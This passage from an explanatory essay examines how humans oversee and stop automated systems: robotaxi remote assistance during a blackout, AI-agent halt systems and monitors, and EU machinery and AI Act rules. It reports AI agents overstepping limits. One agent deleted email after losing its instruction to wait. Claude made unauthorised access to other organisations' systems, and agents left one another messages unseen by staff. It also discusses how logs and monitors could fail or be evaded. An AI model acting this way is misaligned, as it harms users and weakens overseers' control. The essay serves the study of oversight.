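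The backlog also continues after the outage ends. If the lights come back after half an hour and requests fall to 8 a minute, the staff answer 12 more requests a minute than arrive, so they need another 25 minutes to clear the queue.

Late answers can slow the staff further. Suppose one answer in four arrives after the traffic has changed, so the car has to ask again. The staff then resolve only 15 problems a minute, and the backlog grows by 15 a minute instead of 10. Smith suspected something similar in San Francisco, where a poor system for sorting and assigning requests might have caused delays that led to further delays.

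The example overstates the queue because it assumes that waiting cars keep arriving at other dark signals and sending new requests. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, the queue would actually grow more slowly and level off at about 333, but only because a third of the fleet would be standing still.

### One stopped car and three hundred

Engineers design driverless cars to treat stopping as the safe state. California's rules call this a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping is usually the right choice for one car on one street, because other drivers can go round it and its passengers can get out.

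The definition covers the risk of a crash but not the effect on other road users. In another invented example, a city has 3,000 junctions and an ambulance must cross 20 of them. If three cars have stalled at different junctions, the ambulance has about a 2 per cent chance of meeting at least one. If 300 have stalled, the chance is about 88 per cent. Ambulances can often squeeze past, so many of these encounters would delay them by only seconds. The danger comes from the number of stalled cars rather than from anything a single car does.

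Stalled robotaxis can also block each other, as Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout, so operators might have had to free them in a particular order. Staff who answer the oldest request first may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. To clear the jam, they need to see the whole street, which a system that treats each car separately may not show them.

Smith has argued for four years that the engineering standard behind these terms should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under the standard, a level 4 car must reach a safe condition without human help, while a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. The argument is persuasive for a car that waits many minutes, because its safety then depends on a person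 who may not come.

Waymo's caution is still partly justified, because a car that misjudges a junction where the traffic lights are out can kill someone, while a car that waits usually just delays other people. The company told the San Francisco hearing that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in the city than human drivers do. It also points out that the loss of so many traffic lights would have jammed the city anyway. These points justify a car asking a question and waiting briefly, but not a design that sets no limit on the wait.

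### What changed afterwards

Waymo updated its software so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It told the hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training, introduced a system for prioritizing urgent problems, and improved staffing for large incidents. Its representatives would not say how many people it had added, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

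California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, but the blackout did not prompt them. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department released a first draft in April 2025, and one comment period on a revised version closed two days before the fire. Some of the rules implement a 2024 state law.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who know what the car is doing. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to tell their cars to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to sending the instruction, so a car stuck behind two others at a dark junction may receive it promptly and still be unable to leave.

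The rules set no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. A company must describe how it decides how many remote assistants it needs at a given time, but the rules set no minimum number. A second California DMV *Order to Adopt* applies the same requirements to cars in commercial service. A company must therefore answer a fire chief's call within 30 seconds, but it has no deadline for answering a request from a car that is blocking a fire engine.

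The reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must report "vehicle immobilizations", which the department defines as stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves or drives the car. A car that blocks a junction for 15 minutes and then leaves when a remote assistant replies does not count. Under this definition, Waymo might have had to report only about 63 of the stoppages on 20 December.

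The rules are firmer on lost contact. To test cars without a driver, a company must certify that it uses a redundant communications network to monitor each car and its link, and must describe what the car can do if the link fails or degrades. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, noticed that the draft rules lacked such detail on the 30-second duty and largely repeated the words of the law.

Days after the July deadline, heavy traffic following the Independence Day fireworks stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Lurie then asked the state for standards on robotaxis in major events and emergencies, ABC7 San Francisco reported on 17 July (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, a member of Congress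 proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

In November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, so the ban was not a response to overload. It still shows that the department is willing to restrict where a fleet operates. Under the April rules the department can also limit a fleet's size, which more directly affects how many requests a blackout produces. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists both powers.

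### More staff, fewer questions, more authority or an early stop

Hiring more people could shorten the queue, though it would not help a car that has lost its connection. In the invented centre, five more staff would raise capacity to 30 requests a minute, which would stop the queue growing but not clear it. An earthquake that produced 90 requests a minute would need more than 45 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A company can reduce this cost by using staff who serve other cities, and Waymo says it can increase its supply of assistants as demand rises. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

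Reducing the number of questions is far more effective. If better software halves the requests in the example from 30 to 15 a minute, the ten staff can keep up, and the average wait falls to about four seconds. A car that can cross without asking also doesn't depend on the network. Waymo says reducing requests is the main change it has made. This amounts to advance control, because engineers decide beforehand how the car should treat a whole class of junctions, but nobody checks the individual crossing. Waymo should therefore know how often its assistants used to overrule a car's plan at a dark signal. If they almost never did, the checks added delay but little safety.

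A company can also let the car do more when no answer comes. For instance, the software might treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross after a minute without a reply. But requests go unanswered mostly when the staff are overloaded, so this rule would remove the human check in the conditions where the company thought it was needed. It is easier to defend a rule that lets the car leave the traffic lane after a minute and park at the nearest safe kerb, without crossing the junction. The car may find no space on a crowded street, but a fleet that clears even half of its stalled cars this way leaves far more room for ambulances.

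Suspending the service early takes the least preparation. In the example, 20 cars are waiting after two minutes and 300 after half an hour. A company could use the queue as a warning and automatically stop accepting new trips once it passes 20 cars. Requests for help would fall gradually, because cars with passengers would still have to finish their journeys or find somewhere to let people out. The order to suspend service also has to reach the cars, so any car out of contact needs its own rule.

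Suspending robotaxi service harms people who rely on it, and that harm will grow as fleets expand. People who have given up their own cars may need a robotaxi most during a wildfire or a flood, and Smith has called for emergency plans that account for this dependence. Waymo now seems more willing to suspend service. It halted service across the Bay Area on the morning of 18 November 2026 as a storm flooded streets, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

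Reducing the number of questions cars send to staff and adding a rule for leaving the lane should come first, because both still work when the network fails. Suspending service early is the best protection against situations the engineers did not foresee, such as the jam after the fireworks, where better handling of dark signals would not have helped. Extra staff are most useful on ordinary busy days. Koopman and Cummings want companies to obtain further permits as their fleets grow. A regulator could use these permits to test all four measures together by simulating a blackout and measuring how long the cars block the road.

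### Acne prescriptions can wait

In other settings, people can approve a machine's decisions one at a time, and a slow answer matters much less. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne creams to new patients from a short list. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, but reviews later ones only after the AI has issued them.

During the first stage, the patient has no prescription until the physician answers. If the physician is ill for three days, patients have untreated acne for three more days. Each patient is about as well off when three hundred are waiting as when only one is, whereas stopped robotaxis can block an ambulance. Waiting remains safe at the clinic even when many patients are waiting, so the approval rule that failed on San Francisco's streets is reasonable here.

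From the 101st patient on, a backlog no longer delays treatment but is harder to notice. If the AI writes 20 prescriptions a day and the reviewing physician falls two weeks behind, 280 patients could receive prescriptions before anyone spots a recurring mistake. Patients can stop using a cream, which limits the harm but does not remove it, since doctors avoid some acne creams in pregnancy, for example.

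Even if the physician found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, that would be only limited reassurance, as with the 32 remote operations in the Chinese surgery trial. Later reviews so have to be prompt enough to catch what the first stage missed. The clinic could ensure this by pausing new prescriptions whenever the unreviewed ones exceed a set number, though this would delay new patients by a few days.

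## Stopping AI agents

The clinic's AI chooses from a short list of creams, so its owners know roughly the worst it can do. A general-purpose software agent may have access to someone's email, edit a company's code and work for days without a break. Stopping it means switching off a program, but someone must first find out that something is wrong, and the order to stop must reach a computer that will carry it out.

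In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish an agent's model, which proposes actions, from its "harness", the surrounding software that carries them out. The harness can include approval steps, stored passwords, monitoring and recovery procedures. They warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

### Where each control runs

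The parts of a personal agent are often on different computers. The harness may run on the user's own machine while the model runs on its developer's servers, and the email or files that the agent works on may be with a third company. People can intervene at each of these places:

| Measure | What it does | Where it usually runs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Holds an action until a person agrees | In the harness, on the agent's machine or the developer's servers | The person is away, or agrees without reading |
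| Activity log | Records what the agent did | In the harness, sometimes with a copy elsewhere | Nobody reads it, or the record is wrong |
| Automatic alert | Flags suspicious behaviour, often with the help of another model | On the developer's servers | It misses the behaviour, or staff respond late |
| Revocable credential | Lets the account's owner withdraw the agent's access | With the service that holds the account, often a third party | The service honours an old pass until it expires |
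| Halt command | Ends the agent's program or cuts it off from the model | On the agent's machine or the developer's servers | The command depends on the agent to obey it |

Approval prompts work best for short tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that approving single actions is not enough when an agent works for hours or weeks. Each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something the user would have refused.

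OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the entire session. It can pause the agent and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the monitor and other new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which its model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

### The agent that kept deleting email

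In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On Yue's real inbox, it started deleting messages without asking. Yue could not stop it remotely and wrote afterwards, "I had to RUN to my Mac Mini like I was defusing a bomb."

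Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds of emails, and a blog post, *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026), puts the number at more than 200. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. All four accounts appear to rely on what Yue posted, and they agree that she had to end the program or intervene in person at the computer.

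Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the real inbox exceeded that limit, the software replaced earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction to wait. The safeguard had worked in the trial because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

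The safeguard was weak because it was only a sentence in the text the model was working from. If the harness had blocked every delete command until Yue clicked a button, the safeguard would have worked whether or not the model retained the instruction. OpenAI found a similar weakness in its own models, which retained instructions less reliably during long tasks, and trained them to do better. Such training helps, but blocking commands in the harness is more dependable.

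It is less clear why the stop commands failed. According to the blog post, Yue sent them through the messaging app Telegram, which failed to register them. The AI Incident Database describes an agent that carried on despite repeated commands. If Telegram kept the commands from taking effect, Yue lost causal power because her connection to the agent failed. If the commands reached the agent, she still depended on it to obey them. Ending the program at the Mac mini required neither Telegram nor the agent's cooperation.

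That local control worked because Yue was close enough to run to the computer. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second. An owner who reaches the computer in 90 seconds loses 180 emails, while one an hour away could lose 7,200.

An owner who is far from the computer running the agent may do better to revoke the agent's access to the mailbox, which many email services allow from any browser. The agent keeps running but can no longer delete email. This may not take effect immediately, because some services accept access tokens they have already issued until they expire, which can take an hour. Still, revoking access and ending the program are good backups for each other because they depend on different computers.

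Limiting the agent in advance would have been simpler still. Yue could have let it label emails but not delete them, if the email service offered that choice. The software running the agent could also have moved unwanted messages to a folder and kept them for a month. With either limit, being able to stop the agent quickly would have mattered much less.

### A halt order that bypasses the agent

A company that runs thousands of agents can't stop them by sending someone to each computer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company contains its most advanced models during research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI uses a central system named Control Room, which can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

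The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Whenever a job requests more output from the model, the servers running the model check whether the job still has permission. To halt a job, a monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the servers reject the job's next request. The servers briefly store the results of these checks, so a halt order may not take full effect for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

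Control Room avoids the weakness of Yue's messages because the order never passes through the agent. It also does not require each researcher to write a stop function into their own program (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

Agents can still do a lot in the 35 seconds before a halt takes full effect. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. If each agent in a group that size took one action every five seconds, the group could take 70,000 actions in that time. Cutting off the model does not undo those actions, and it may not end an ordinary program that an agent has already started, such as a long copying job.

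### If the halt system fails

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An emergency stop that needs a constant current works the same way. This design also makes it less dangerous for Control Room and the equipment around it to rely on the same infrastructure, because a fault that disables both should stop the agents rather than leave them running unsupervised. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the company built the system to keep working when other systems fail.

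Refusing by default does not protect against every fault. Control Room might appear to work but keep confirming permission for a job that staff have ordered it to stop, much as two crushed wires can bypass a stop button. A company can check for this by regularly halting a harmless job and timing how long it takes to stop.

The public accounts explain Control Room's design in more detail than its testing. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI continually has its strongest models attack the barriers that keep research agents off the internet. Those attacks test containment, a separate safeguard from the halt. It is unclear how often OpenAI rehearses a halt, whether it has tried one while other systems were down, or whether anyone outside the company has timed one.

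In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train their most advanced models. This documentation would be a natural place to publish the results of halt drills.

Control Room covers all OpenAI research jobs that use the company's most advanced models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public models run on a more centralised system with its own way to take them offline, so the 35-second figure does not apply to stopping a customer's agent.

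### Someone has to know

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent gained limited internet access during training. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

The agent therefore ran for up to 168 minutes after the behaviour began. A 35-second halt would make up about 0.35 per cent of that time. OpenAI's timeline does not separate the time staff spent deciding whether to stop the job from the time they took to stop it. If most of the delay came from deciding, a faster halt would not have helped much.

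OpenAI had already published a rule for such delays in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of further delay. If it applied to the September alert, the job ran about two hours too long. OpenAI's November document describes a stricter arrangement for this kind of event, in which the job stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

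Halting an agent also does little against an action that takes only a moment. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. In one type of case, Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a live site.

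Once Claude had submitted such a form, no halt system could have recalled it. Only a safeguard that acted beforehand, such as an approval prompt or a lack of internet access, could have prevented the submission. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Detecting a submission quickly is still useful, because the company can then warn the site's owner and stop Claude from doing the same thing elsewhere.

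The OpenAI and Anthropic cases involve different measures, so comparing them does not show which company oversees its agents better. They show that a halt within 35 seconds is of little use until someone knows it is needed, which can take months. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agents had left one another messages for months without employees knowing. At the time, the company monitored only what it considered its highest-risk work.

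### Searching 481 million records

Another Anthropic case shows how difficult detection can be. During security tests built by an outside partner, Claude was supposed to have no internet access. A configuration mistake left it connected, and in four incidents Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The people who relied on the lack of internet access as an advance control did not know it had failed.

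Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the model wrote and did. The search missed another set of transcripts, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed.

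People could not have done that review themselves. At one minute per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take about 153,000 hours, or 77 years for one person working full time. But Claude was checking on Claude, and if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of misconduct, it may do so both when it acts and when it reviews.

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that detected only three-quarters of such incidents would still have about a 32 per cent chance of finding all four. The incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so the result is weaker evidence about misconduct in other settings.

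METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

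The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication. Their judgement matters for future models because a model's limited abilities protect people only until a more capable model replaces it. Better monitoring would then have to replace that protection.

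In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (METR, 2026), Rein argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure. Rein notes that recent agents have left plenty of evidence of their misconduct, but future ones might not. A log that the agent can edit is therefore a poor basis for oversight. It is much better to keep a copy on a separate computer, where the agent can add entries but not remove them.

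### Pausing or carrying on

Any agent that people monitor needs a rule for what to do when the monitoring or the approver is unavailable. Jobs under Control Room stop in that case. Yue's agent carried on without approval, though nobody had decided that it should.

Letting an agent keep working while oversight is down can be reasonable if that oversight consists of reviewing the work afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes such "asynchronous monitoring" from "blocking interventions", which prevent or delay an action. If asynchronous monitoring fails for a day while an agent is drafting reports, staff can read the drafts the next morning. The same outage is much more dangerous if the agent is sending payments.

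A company can set different rules for different agent actions during a monitoring failure. The agent might continue to read files and write drafts, and make up to, say, 50 changes that staff can easily reverse. It would wait before deleting anything, spending money or contacting people outside the company. To enforce this, the company could issue credentials for risky actions that expire after ten minutes, and renew them only while the monitor was working. If the monitor failed, those permissions would lapse without anyone having to notice the failure.

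Pausing everything can weaken oversight. If an agent stops every night because its approver is asleep, the user may become impatient and give it blanket permission, which leaves less oversight than a narrower rule would have. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. A company under pressure may also be tempted to monitor less because monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it covers.

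Pausing has no obvious meaning for some agents. Goldman describes a system at a large retailer that investigates possible cyberattacks. According to its developer, a wrong decision either blocks legitimate customers or lets an attacker into the network. If such an agent stops, the network must either admit everyone the agent would have checked or keep them all out. The designers must choose a rule in advance, and the better one may be different for a page that shows shoes than for one that changes bank details.

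A central system that halts everything when it fails can also stop a lot of harmless work, as Facebook's name servers did when they all lost contact at once. OpenAI can accept this for research, where the main consequence is delay. A hospital that used agents to order medicines would need a way to keep placing essential orders.

### A half-finished database change

Pausing an agent partway through a task can do harm. Suppose an online shop records its customers' credit in pounds, and an agent is converting 1,000 accounts to pence. It multiplies each balance by 100, so 40 becomes 4,000, and it will change the website to read balances as pence once it has converted every account. If someone pauses the agent before then, a customer whose £40 has already been converted will appear to have £4,000.

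After 600 accounts, the monitoring service fails and the agent pauses. The website still reads every number as pounds, so a customer who had £40 now appears to have £4,000 and can spend it. If all 600 customers had £40, the shop shows them a total of £2.4 million in credit instead of £24,000. The agent would have finished in two more minutes, but the engineer who could let it continue will be asleep for another seven hours.

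The standard protection against this is a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either in full or not at all. If the agent stops at account 600, the database discards the unfinished changes and every balance returns to its old value. The database does this without the agent, the monitor or the engineer, so an interrupted change still ends in a safe state.

A database transaction can't cover changes made outside that database. In this example, it would not include the change to the website, so the engineer should also close the shop's checkout until both steps are complete. *See what's happening. Control what happens next*, by Temporal, a company that sells software for managing such processes, describes an order that the customer has paid for but the shop has not started to prepare. The payment and the goods may be recorded in different companies' systems, in which case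 no single database can reverse both. Temporal's software records each completed step, so staff can see where the process stopped and either resume it or refund the customer.

Whether the agent should finish its current step depends on why someone wants it to stop. If the monitor has failed but nobody suspects the agent, letting the agent complete a short step that an engineer has already approved is usually safer than leaving the step half done. If an alert suggests that the agent is misbehaving, staff should cut it off at once, because letting it finish would mean trusting it. The half-done step can then be repaired through the database or by an engineer.

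An agent that works on important records needs two commands, one to stop at the next safe point and one to stop immediately. According to public accounts, Control Room provides the immediate stop by refusing a job's next request, whatever stage the work has reached. Stopping a research job partway through seldom affects outsiders.

### When stopping costs too much

An organisation may have an excellent halt system and still be unable to do without the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons why a simple "off switch" may not be enough. On this objection, a halt system does not give people meaningful control if they depend on the agent too much to use it.

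To see how dependence works, suppose an insurance company uses an agent to handle claims, and an alert suggests that the agent may be paying fraudulent ones. The company will lose $400,000 if it ignores a correct alert. In the agent's first year, the company still employs its old claims staff, so stopping the agent for a day costs only $10,000. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is right exceeds 2.5 per cent ($10,000 divided by $400,000).

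Two years later, most of the claims staff have left, and stopping the agent for a day costs $100,000. The same calculation now gives a threshold of 25 per cent. An alert with a 10 per cent chance of being right would have justified stopping the agent in the first year, but no longer does. The company now tolerates ten times the risk it did in the first year, even though nobody has changed the halt system.

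The objection is therefore right that dependence can weaken control even when every component of the oversight channel works. Gaube and colleagues' concept of intervention feasibility covers this, since it requires an action to be worth its cost. But a company can still stop an agent when doing so is expensive. If the possible loss were $10 million, even the dependent company should stop the agent whenever the alert had more than a 1 per cent chance of being right.

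OpenAI has also shown that a company can bear large costs. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable ones from 20 September to 1 October. It acknowledged that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Those pauses mostly affected OpenAI's own work, however. An eleven-day pause would be much harder for a company whose customers rely on an agent every hour.

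Organisations can limit the disruption caused by stopping an AI agent. The insurer could suspend payments above $1,000 while the agent kept answering questions, or switch to another supplier's model. It could also keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate work to AI may still keep real decision rights and the option of replacing the AI. These measures cost money every year, as a second control centre does, and are easiest to arrange before the original staff leave.

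The insurer can find out how dependent it has become on the agent by switching it off for one ordinary day every few months. Staff would learn which claims they can no longer process, and managers could measure the disruption and use that measurement when deciding whether to stop the agent after an alert. A test on an ordinary day will understate the disruption of stopping the agent after a major storm, when claims surge and the company needs it most.

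## European machinery and AI law

OpenAI designed Control Room to its own specification. Companies that sell machines in the European Union have less freedom, because machinery law sets rules for what happens when a control signal disappears. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, but has no specific rule for when the equipment they use for oversight fails.

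### When the signal disappears

The Machinery Directive of 2006 sets safety requirements for most equipment with powered moving parts, from bread slicers to cranes. For wireless control, the consolidated text published by the European Union (2019) requires that "an automatic stop must be activated when correct control signals are not received". The rule explicitly covers loss of communication, so a hoist must stop if the battery in its operator's handset dies.

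*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under its general rule on wireless control, a failed or faulty connection "shall not lead to a hazardous situation". The old rule prescribed the machine's response, but the new one lets the manufacturer choose any response that meets this requirement. This is better for a machine that is dangerous to stop, such as a wirelessly controlled fan that clears fumes from a tunnel.

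The new rule is harder to check than the old one, which an inspector can test by switching off the handset and watching the machine. Under the new rule, the inspector must also judge whether what the machine does next is hazardous. The Pentagon dropped a similarly testable rule when it removed its clause on lost communications.

Both laws still prescribe a fixed response for machines that a person drives by remote control. These machines must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time. Neither law sets the time, so the manufacturer has to choose it.

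The European Union also extended an older rule about power cuts to cover communication networks. When a machine's network connection fails, fluctuates or returns, the machine must not start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding or ignore a stop command it has already received. An unexpected start when the connection returns could injure a worker who is reaching into the stopped machine to free a stuck box. Where the risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference, which plausibly includes someone jamming the signal.

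### Why an emergency stop needs its own route

Both machinery laws require most machines to have an emergency stop that is "available and operational at all times". The stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The laws exempt hand-held tools and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

The international standard ISO 13850 gives the design principles for emergency stops in more detail. An emergency stop is meant to let anyone nearby avert danger with a single action, without having to understand what has gone wrong. The normal control system may be the cause of the emergency. If its software freezes while a robotic arm is swinging, a button that only sends a signal to that software will do nothing. Designers therefore give the emergency stop its own route to the motor's power supply, through either dedicated wiring or a separate safety controller that checks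 itself for faults.

The standard also requires the stop function to meet at least "performance level c", which allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. At that limit, a machine running day and night would lose its emergency stop about once every 38 years.

How likely the stop is to work when someone needs it also depends on how soon people discover a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ* and people test the stop at intervals of *T* hours, the chance of finding it dead at a random moment is approximately

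*λT* / 2

With *λ* at three failures per million hours and a test once a year, the chance that the button fails when needed is about 1.3 per cent, or one in 76. Testing it every eight-hour shift reduces that chance more than a thousandfold, to about one in 83,000. In the factory example, such a test would have revealed Ben's cut wire before Monday's shift began.

A person may try to stop a machine with a wireless handset that has lost its connection. ISO 13850 requires at least one emergency stop to be permanently available on the machine. It also calls for measures that keep people from confusing active and inactive buttons, such as a light that comes on only when the button is active. FME's *Cableless control of machinery* (2024), guidance from a Dutch industry federation, lists signal verification as an extra measure for an emergency stop on an ordinary phone or tablet.

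### A warehouse robot supervised from another city

In an invented example, a robot carries pallets around a warehouse in Lyon at 1.5 metres a second. It steers itself and uses a laser scanner to avoid people. A supervisor in Lille watches it over the internet and can stop it, but then the connection drops.

Under the 2006 directive, the answer depends on whether the robot counts as wirelessly controlled. The manufacturer could argue that the robot controls itself and receives only occasional orders from Lille, so no control signal is missing. The European Union wrote the directive's rules on mobile machines with a driver in mind, and they don't mention a supervisor who checks on the machine occasionally.

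The new regulation fills this gap. It defines a supervisory function as remote, "non permanent" surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and sends limited orders. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The function must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras, and while its protective devices work. Read literally, this would block a remote stop when the video fails but the command link still works, which is acceptable only if the machine stops by itself.

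Another sentence appears to require the machine to stop when the connection drops, because it bars the machine from operating while its supervisory function is inactive. The European Union defines that function by the ability to receive information and give orders, and a supervisor with no connection can do neither. A manufacturer would therefore have a weak case for arguing that the function is still switched on during a dropped connection. The manufacturer might also argue that supervision need not be permanent, but "non permanent" more naturally means that the supervisor may look away for a while.

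The regulation sets no time limit for stopping the robot after it loses its connection. The robot travels 75 centimetres if it waits half a second before treating the connection as lost, and 15 metres if it waits ten seconds. The longer wait is less dangerous than it sounds, because the robot must carry out its safety functions by itself even when someone is supervising it. It must also work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles, and some robots must do both. The scanner in Lyon therefore has to protect workers whether or not anyone in Lille is watching.

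If the robot loses its connection and stops in front of a fire door, the dropped connection may have created a hazard, which the rule on network failures forbids. The sensible design would have the robot clear the doorway under its own safety functions and then stop. A strict reading of the ban on operating without supervision might forbid even that short drive, so official guidance would help.

Workers in Lyon could also press a red emergency-stop button on the robot. In both machinery laws, the emergency-stop section does not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function, which has separate braking rules. Makers of driverless trucks normally fit these buttons anyway.

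### What the AI Act requires of oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

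The Act does not define a safe state, however, and providers must supply the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits they cannot override and should respond to their human operator. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text with this year's changes marked. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Providers may use redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require it.

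Neither article expressly requires oversight to keep working when its own channel fails. Article 14 arguably implies such a duty, because nobody can effectively oversee a system "in use" through a screen that isn't working. On that reading, the provider must design the system either to keep the channel working or to stop when the channel fails. On the opposite reading, Article 14 concerns design, and a system with a good review screen is still one that people can oversee, even if a server is temporarily down. The first reading fits the article's purpose better, but no court has had to choose between them because the duties do not yet apply.

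Article 15 could even work against oversight. An AI system that keeps producing results while its overseers' screens are down is resilient in one sense, and if a provider measures robustness by uninterrupted output, it will treat a pause when oversight is lost as a fault.

The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Article 26, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from a German engineering association, describes design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. If an outside company hosts the review screen, keeping it running may end up being neither party's responsibility.

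### Later dates and a draft standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 15 unchanged, but they no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The dates are now:

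| Rules | Example they cover | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | The warehouse robot | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | A robot that relies on high-risk AI to detect people | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

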